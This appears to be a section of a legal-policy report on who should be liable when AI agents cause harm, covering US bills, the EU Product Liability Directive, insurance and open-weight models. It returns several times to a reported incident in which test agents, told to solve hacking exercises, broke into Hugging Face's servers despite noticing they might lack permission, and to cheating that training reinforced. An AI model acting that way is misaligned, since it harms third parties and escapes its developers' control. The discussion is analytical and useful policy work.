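Law-Following AI is a proposal to design agents that refuse to break the law, even when their users want them to. But an agent cannot currently break the law, because laws impose duties on persons. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling AIs to follow the law with telling cows to follow it.

One solution is a legal fiction under which an agent counts as breaking the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. The no-fault proposal works roughly this way, and it requires no new kind of legal actor. O'Keefe prefers to give agents real legal duties but no rights. A court could then find that an agent had violated the CFAA in the same sense that a person can.

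O'Keefe's strongest argument is that agents may come to do things that no human could. An agent might copy itself, reason almost perfectly about what its copies are thinking, erase its own memory or deal with hundreds of people at once. A juror cannot easily imagine a person who did all of that and decide whether that person would be guilty. The Hugging Face attack already has some of this strangeness, since hundreds of agents shared discoveries and took on each other's goals. The fiction also cannot handle laws that apply only to AI, because no human could break them. With real duties, legislators could write rules about when several copies count as one actor and what intent means for an AI. (A breach by the agent would also give the employer's kind of liability a wrong to attach to, which it currently lacks.)

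Imposing a duty on an agent does not settle who pays or goes to prison when the agent breaches it. The agent has no money and may not exist a week later. O'Keefe's approach would let a court find that something unlawful had happened, but legislators would still need a separate rule to make OpenAI liable for it.

A legal duty would not necessarily change what agents do, either. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had recognised that they might lack permission, and the attack went ahead anyway. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during the training of a predecessor of the main model, and that training had then reinforced them. Even if a law forbade the intrusion, the developer would still have to train agents that stop, which is a technical problem companies have not solved. The duty would be more useful as a standard for that training, because a developer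 could test whether its agents refuse illegal actions before giving them important work.

### Using the agent's design as evidence against people

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would have courts examine how the agent works for evidence of what the people behind it did wrong. They would not give the agent duties or treat its intent as the company's.

They look at three characteristics of the agent: how strongly it pursues a goal, which stands in for intent; its ability to predict consequences, which stands in for foresight; and its safety features, which stand in for the standard of care. The court would then draw a graph showing which people, companies and AI systems influenced which others, and use it to divide the blame among developers, deployers and users. In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that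 copy large amounts of protected material. The user's request was lawful and the copying agents cannot be sued, so the graph would help a court find the design choices that made the copying likely.

The agents in the Hugging Face case rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises in the test, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A court could consider whether a careful developer would have given such persistent agents hacking exercises that might have no solution, with no safe way to stop trying. It could also consider whether the isolation was strong enough to contain a model that OpenAI expected to be good at breaking out.

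This approach seems fairer than a fictional intent because it leads back to decisions that people actually made. It also suits large numbers of actions, because a court would not have to judge 17,600 of them one by one if a few choices about training, safeguards and monitoring explained most of them. But the graph could be hard to draw. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and OpenAI held most of the records, so a victim would have trouble starting without its cooperation.

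Hindsight could also distort a court's judgment. OpenAI found the worrying trends in its training data after the attack, using a monitor it had improved with what it learned from the investigation. The same signs may have been much harder to see in June among everything else the agents were doing. A fair court would have to judge OpenAI by what reasonable monitoring would have revealed then.

An agent's relentless pursuit of its goals may show that its developer was careless, or even reckless, but it does not show that anyone meant to enter Hugging Face's computers. Operational Agency could therefore strengthen a negligence claim without proving the intent needed for a crime under the CFAA. This kind of evidence would be much more useful to prosecutors if legislators created an offence of recklessly running a dangerous system, as Mishcon de Reya's question suggests they might. Prosecutors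 would then have to show that a particular manager knew of the danger and went ahead. At OpenAI, the best evidence of that might be who had heard about the message board before the tests resumed.

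## Bills and laws that choose who pays

OpenAI could afford to pay for whatever its agents damaged at Hugging Face. Many companies that run agents could not pay for a serious accident, so victims would bear most of the loss under a law that makes only the operator liable.

Suppose a company worth $1 million uses an AI agent to save electricity at 50 refrigerated warehouses. One hot night, when power is expensive, the agent turns off the cooling at all of them and spoils $1 million of food at each. The food belongs to wholesalers who have no contract with the company or with the large developer whose model it uses. If a court makes the company pay, the wholesalers will share at most $1 million, or two cents for each dollar they lost, and the company will be judgment-proof for the other $49 million.

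Several American bills and a European directive would let some victims claim compensation from someone richer, usually the developer. They cover different victims and harms. The Trump administration doubts that America needs any new laws.

### Whether existing law is enough

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that "the best way to guarantee safety" is for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). He and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules.

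Bessent's principle, taken literally, would need a new law. At present a victim can generally recover damages from a developer only by proving carelessness or a defect, and American courts disagree about when software counts as a product that can be legally defective. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability for some frontier AI, thinks an agent could do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody liable. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, adds that it is uncertain whether the company that built a model or the business that used it would be to blame.

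Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also thinks it is too early for new laws, but his reasoning points to a different defendant. At a Reuters event on 25 September, when asked about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website, he said he would resist the idea that agents have "wills and desires of their own". He considers them tools, and said that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences (quoted in Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*).

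When OpenAI tests its own models, it is both the developer and the user, so Bessent and Ferguson would hold the same company responsible. In the warehouse case, Bessent's principle would make the developer pay the full $50 million, while under Ferguson's the wholesalers would have to claim from a company with $1 million. Ferguson took a similar position in 2024, when he dissented from the commission's decision to penalise Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He thought punishing a developer for how others might misuse a general tool went too far.

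Ferguson also said that audit trails show agents doing what people instructed them to do, which is only loosely true of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had told its agents to solve hacking exercises, and they went to another company's servers for the answers. The hammer comparison leaves out that step, but it helps stop companies from blaming their software, which is also the aim of California's AB 316.

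The commission has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, according to reports cited in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. Such logs would resemble the audit trail in the API Liability Framework. They would help a regulator find out what went wrong at the warehouses, but they would not increase the $1 million.

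The case for relying on existing law is that judges can adapt it. Paul Ohm told senators that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, but he still wanted Congress to add to it. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that he proposed letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the federal hacking statute when an agent commits a cyberattack. He would reserve strict liability for serious injuries and deaths. Judges adapt the law slowly because they must wait until someone is harmed and sues. The patients who sued Cigna in 2023 will wait more than four years for a trial.

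### Making reckless hacking by an agent a crime

On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking statute whose intent requirement makes the Hugging Face attack hard to prosecute.

According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to take reasonable measures against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agents would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. Proving that an operator knew this would be nearly as hard as proving a case under the present law. Roll Call instead describes the operator's fault as reckless deployment, which could be much easier to prove.

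"Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is an unusual basis for a serious crime. OpenAI could not have denied knowing that its models could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it, so a trial would have been about whether it had isolated them well enough. The same test could apply to the developer of an ordinary coding model, since a model that is good at writing software can usually find weaknesses in it. That developer would have to rely on having taken reasonable precautions, and nobody has yet settled what those are.

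Murphy said executives should be punished too, possibly with prison. This seems fair for an executive who heard about the agents' message board and let the tests resume, but it would be very harsh for one who never heard about it, even if a better manager would have found out. The dissenters in John Park's case raised a similar objection, although his fines came to only $250.

The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases under the bill. A wider offence would presumably also help victims sue. It would not help the wholesalers, because the agent had permission to control the cooling and did not hack anything.

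### Treating an AI model as a product

Hawley's earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, is much broader. He introduced it in 2025 with Dick Durbin, a Democrat. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would make developers liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises about what their systems do.

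American courts often decide whether a design is defective by considering whether the maker could have used a reasonable safer one. The wholesalers might argue that the model should have checked the temperature before it turned off a refrigerator. The developer might reply that its customer should have set a limit. In practice this can look much like an argument about negligence, although it concerns the model rather than how careful the developer was.

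The bill treats deployers as developers only if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it. If a deployer did neither, and the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss the deployer from the case. The warehouse company could therefore leave the federal case even if it carelessly failed to set a temperature limit. The wholesalers could presumably still sue it under state negligence law, which the bill displaces only where the two conflict.

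A deployer must pay what the developer owes if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. It can then claim the money back from the developer, but a claim against a bankrupt company is not worth much. This rule helps victims if the deployer has enough money to pay, as a bank or an airline might. A deployer with only $1 million still could not fully compensate the wholesalers.

The bill would let individuals, groups of individuals, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general sue within four years of when the victim discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. It would also cover harm that happened before it became law, which could compensate people who have already lost money but cannot change how careful developers were at the time.

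The European Union has already adopted such a law, the revised Product Liability Directive. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A person can claim without proving fault if a defect causes injury, damages their property or destroys data not used for work. Anyone who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer.

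Hennis concludes that European law reaches the same result as Ferguson, with liability following control. That conclusion fits the rule about modifications, but otherwise European law and Ferguson differ a great deal. Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable to a consumer for someone else's instruction if the product was defective.

The directive would not help the wholesalers either, because the food was business stock. It also would not cover the travel firm's wasted fares, which are neither an injury nor damage to property. A family whose AI-controlled freezer spoiled its food would have a better claim.

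In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, a companion law for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness had led to the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Injured consumers still get some of this help because the Product Liability Directive has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions, but European wholesalers would have to prove carelessness under each country's ordinary law.

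### A button that nobody can use

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* for American states. The draft treats the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer and, like AB 316, rules out the defence that the model acted autonomously.

A court applying the bill would have to consider whether a person could really have understood the model's actions and prevented the harm. Approval of each action might be a suitable control for a model that works interactively with a user, and real-time monitoring might suit one that works with human supervision. For a model that works by itself, the court would look for limits set in advance, continued monitoring and a way to stop it. The bill therefore does not treat per-action approval as the best control for every agent.

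Under the bill, a developer also could not defeat a claim just by pointing to a control that is "impractical to exercise under realistic operational conditions". In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, only 13.6 percent of testers refused the dangerous one. A developer that relied on an approval button would have to explain why it expected its customers to do better. Courts would also have to consider whether the developer tested its controls under realistic conditions, which would give developers a reason to run such experiments.

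If the model was defective, the bill would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable to the extent that each helped to cause the harm, so a victim could collect the full damages from any one of them. Suppose a court finds the developer 30 percent responsible for the spoiled food and the warehouse company 70 percent. If each had to pay only its own share, the developer would pay $15 million and the company its last $1 million, so the wholesalers would receive $16 million. Under joint and several liability, they could collect all $50 million from the developer. The developer could then claim $35 million from the company, but would get at most $1 million.

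The developer could reasonably object to paying $49 million when it was 30 percent responsible. But if it did not cover the share of the company that cannot pay, the wholesalers would bear that loss, and they did nothing wrong.

### Paying without a defect

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Of the American proposals, this is probably the closest to what Bessent described and the most likely to get the wholesalers their money.

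The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would also impose strict liability, but only for disasters. A frontier developer would have to pay if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1 billion of property damage. The bill applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and exempts deployers and users.

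The wholesalers' $50 million is far below the threshold. However, the bill counts harm over any 12-month period as well as in a single event, so 20 such accidents in a year could reach $1 billion. This is sensible for agents, which may do great damage through many separate mistakes. But a developer that caused harm just below the threshold would owe nothing under this bill, and victims would have to rely on other laws.

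The table compares the six laws and proposals.

| Law or proposal | Who is liable | What someone has to prove | Civil or criminal | Who may bring a case | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | Reckless operation, or a developer's failure to take reasonable measures against hacking | Both | US and state attorneys general, and presumably victims | Announced October 2026 |
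| CLAIM Act | Developers | That the agent caused harm | Civil | People harmed | Draft, October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, sometimes deployers | A defect, inadequate warning or broken promise | Civil | Individuals, groups, US and state attorneys general | Introduced 2025 |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developers, distributors and deployers | A defective model | Civil | Victims, under state law | Model bill |
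| Catastrophic harm bill | Frontier developers | That the model caused a catastrophe | Civil | Victims, groups, attorney general | Model bill, July 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including AI providers | A defective product | Civil | Injured individuals | Due in national law by 9 December 2026 |

None of these texts makes liability depend on a human having reviewed the action that did the harm. Except for the hacking bill, they also say little about punishing individual executives. (Senator Warner's S. 5051 would help to identify an agent's provider, but mostly leaves open who pays.)

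### The cheapest way to prevent an accident

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. At the warehouses, that may well be the company that ran the agent, because it could fit each warehouse with a simple device that turns the cooling back on when the temperature rises too far. If the devices cost $100,000 a year and reduced the yearly chance of the accident from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, the expected annual loss would fall from $500,000 to $100,000, saving four times what the devices cost.

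Negligence law can handle this case. In a 1947 decision about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm the precaution can be expected to prevent. The devices cost $100,000 and prevent $400,000 of expected harm, so omitting them would be careless under that test. A court can also see whether a company installed them.

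Courts cannot check every precaution a developer takes. Suppose the developer's engineers could spend $2 million reading records of the model's training, looking for signs that it sacrifices safety to save money. Years later, a judge could hardly tell whether they had read the records closely or skimmed them. Under negligence law, a developer that takes all the precautions a court can check has little to gain from reading closely. Under strict liability, every accident the developer prevents saves it money, even if nobody else learns how it prevented them.

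Strict liability can also affect how much a company uses its agents. Suppose each action earns one cent of profit and causes an average of two cents of harm to other people, however careful the company is. At three million actions a day, the company earns $30,000 and does $60,000 of harm. Negligence law would let it continue because it took reasonable care. Under strict liability, it would lose $30,000 a day until it found a safer method or stopped. Nobody would need to review the three million actions, although victims would still have to show which losses the agent had caused.

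Negligence law can also discourage companies from looking for danger, because what they find may become evidence against them. The developer might therefore skip testing whether its model will turn off safety equipment to cut costs, especially if nobody else in the industry runs that test. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the spoiled food whether or not it had tested the model, so it would have a reason to run the test.

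Legislators can reduce this difficulty without adopting strict liability. The Hawley–Murphy bill covers what a developer should have known, so deliberate ignorance would be a poor defence. The institute's product bill would require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer could not produce these records, the court could assume the worst about what they would have covered. Skipping tests would therefore also be risky, because the developer would have no results to produce.

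There are good arguments against making developers strictly liable for everything. A strictly liable developer pays for all of the harm while users keep much of the benefit, so it might withdraw an agent that does more good than harm. Some Republican senators worry that regulation would help China overtake American companies. And if the developer always pays, its customers have less reason to buy a $100,000 device. The developer often does not know what equipment an agent controls, let alone whether that equipment has a backup. Dividing responsibility between developers and operators deals with this better than making the developer pay for everything, as long as the operator has some money to lose.

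### What compulsory insurance would change

The warehouse company has only $1 million to lose, so without insurance its expected loss from the accident is 1 percent of that, or $10,000 a year. The devices would reduce this to $2,000, saving the company $8,000 a year at a cost of $100,000. It would probably not buy them, even though a court would certainly find it careless. Strict liability would not help, because the company still could not pay more than $1 million.

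A law could require such companies to carry insurance before they let agents control anything dangerous. The table below assumes that premiums equal the expected cost of claims and are lower for companies that install the devices. Real premiums would be higher because insurers have expenses and want a profit.

| Compulsory insurance | Most that the wholesalers could receive | What the devices save the company each year |
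|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $8,000 |
| $5 million | $6 million | $48,000 |
| $11.5 million | $12.5 million | $100,000 |
| $50 million | $50 million | $400,000 |

With $5 million of insurance, the devices would still cost more than they saved. At $11.5 million, the company would break even on them, but the wholesalers would get back only a quarter of their losses. In this example, preventing accidents takes much less insurance than compensating for them in full.

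With $50 million of cover, the premium would be $500,000 a year without the devices and $100,000 with them. The insurance and devices together would cost $200,000. If the company earned $300,000 a year before these costs, it could stay in business. If it earned $150,000, it would have to raise its prices or close. Closing may be the right result, since its customers would not be willing to pay for the risk it imposed on other people's food.

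All of this depends on the insurer knowing who has installed the devices. The insurer can inspect a thermostat fairly easily, but may find it much harder to judge whether an operator writes careful instructions for its agent. If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, a fully insured company has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one, because it no longer risks its own $1 million. Insurers could respond by testing agents themselves, or by refusing to cover companies that let an agent change its own limits.

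Compulsory insurance has the great advantage that victims do not need to find a rich developer or prove that a model was defective. The wholesalers would have a $50 million claim against the company if it was negligent or, if operators were strictly liable, simply because its agent did the damage. British law on self-driving cars goes further by making the insurer pay first and claim against the manufacturer afterwards.

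### What developer liability would change

The operator cannot take some precautions, such as training the model better. Suppose 1,000 companies like this one use the same model, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of a $50 million accident. Together they would have about ten accidents a year, causing $500 million of losses. The developer could halve the risk by spending $20 million a year on better training, which would prevent $250 million of expected losses. But if only the operators were liable, and each could lose only $1 million in an accident, halving the risk would save each of them $5,000 a year, or $5 million altogether. They would not pay $20 million for it, even if they could agree to share the cost.

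A developer that had to pay for the accidents would do the training. It would also raise its prices by about $270,000 a year for each company to cover the training and the remaining accidents. It could charge less to customers that installed the devices, or refuse to let the model control refrigerators without them. The developer would then act a little like the brokers under the Market Access Rule, who have to check their customers' orders because the orders pass through them.

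Developer liability and insurance both become less reliable when many accidents have the same cause. If a faulty update made all 1,000 agents turn off the cooling on the same night, the loss would be $50 billion. An insurer that had planned for about ten claims a year could go bankrupt, and so could many developers. Developers can be judgment-proof too, which matters particularly for the catastrophes in the institute's strict liability bill. In the American nuclear industry, each plant must carry private insurance, and all plants must contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. AI developers could have a similar common fund, although it would be hard to decide how much each should pay in. Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near-disasters could also deter developers by making them pay while they still had the money.

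### Models that anyone can download

Developers have less control over an open-weight model because users can download it, run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards. If the warehouse company had used one, the developer could not have monitored the agent, withdrawn the faulty version or required a backup device, and might not have known that the company existed.

The institute's catastrophic harm bill would keep a developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after it released a model's weights. Under its product bill, a developer could escape liability if someone else had altered the model in an unforeseeable way that caused the harm, but not if the developer should have known that releasing the weights would make the alteration possible. People regularly strip the safeguards from open models, so a developer would have trouble arguing that it did not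 expect this. The EU directive is more lenient and exempts free and open-source software unless it is supplied commercially.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they say strengthen cyber defence and transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts this. Strict liability could have some of the same effect as a ban, because a developer that gives its model away cannot raise the price to cover accidents. If the danger is serious enough, this may be a good reason not to release the weights. With a less dangerous model, users could lose a useful free product because of accidents at a few badly run warehouses.

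Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and an American judgment against a Chinese company may be hard to collect. The AI LEAD Act would bar foreign developers from offering their systems in the United States unless they appointed someone there to receive lawsuits. That person could accept the wholesalers' lawsuit but might not have $50 million to pay them. The bill would then hold the warehouse company liable in the developer's place. Requiring operators to carry insurance seems more useful, because it works regardless of which model they use. But a hobbyist who runs an agent at home could easily ignore the requirement, as some drivers do with car insurance.

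### Contracts that push the loss downstream

A developer can also try to pass its liability to its customers. Its contract might require a customer to indemnify it, which means reimbursing it for whatever it has to pay other people. Suppose the warehouse company had signed such a contract and the wholesalers collected $50 million from the developer. The developer could demand all of it back, but that would bankrupt the company, and the developer would recover at most $1 million.

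Such a contract matters much more if the customer is rich. A large supermarket chain that ran the same agent and had promised to indemnify the developer would pay the whole $50 million. The victims would be no worse off, but the developer would have less reason to make the model safer, unless the chain insisted on a lower price to make up for the risk.

Both of the institute's bills would void these promises. The institute reasons that small companies have little ability to test or repair a frontier model. That is true of the warehouse company, but less obviously true of the supermarket chain, which has lawyers and engineers and can choose other suppliers. The chain might know much more about refrigeration than the developer does, and might accept the risk in return for a cheaper model. A narrower rule could protect small customers and still let large ones make that bargain.

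The AI LEAD Act comes closer to this. It would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive a party's rights or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm from AI, whether the contract is between a developer and a deployer or between either of them and a consumer. Courts would have to decide which limits are unreasonable, so companies would be less sure of their position than under an outright ban. The Act would also stop a company from using its terms of service to rule out a particular court or procedure, which could matter a great deal to consumers. Ten thousand customers who had each lost $650 to the same faulty chatbot could then sue together, even if the terms they had accepted forbade it.
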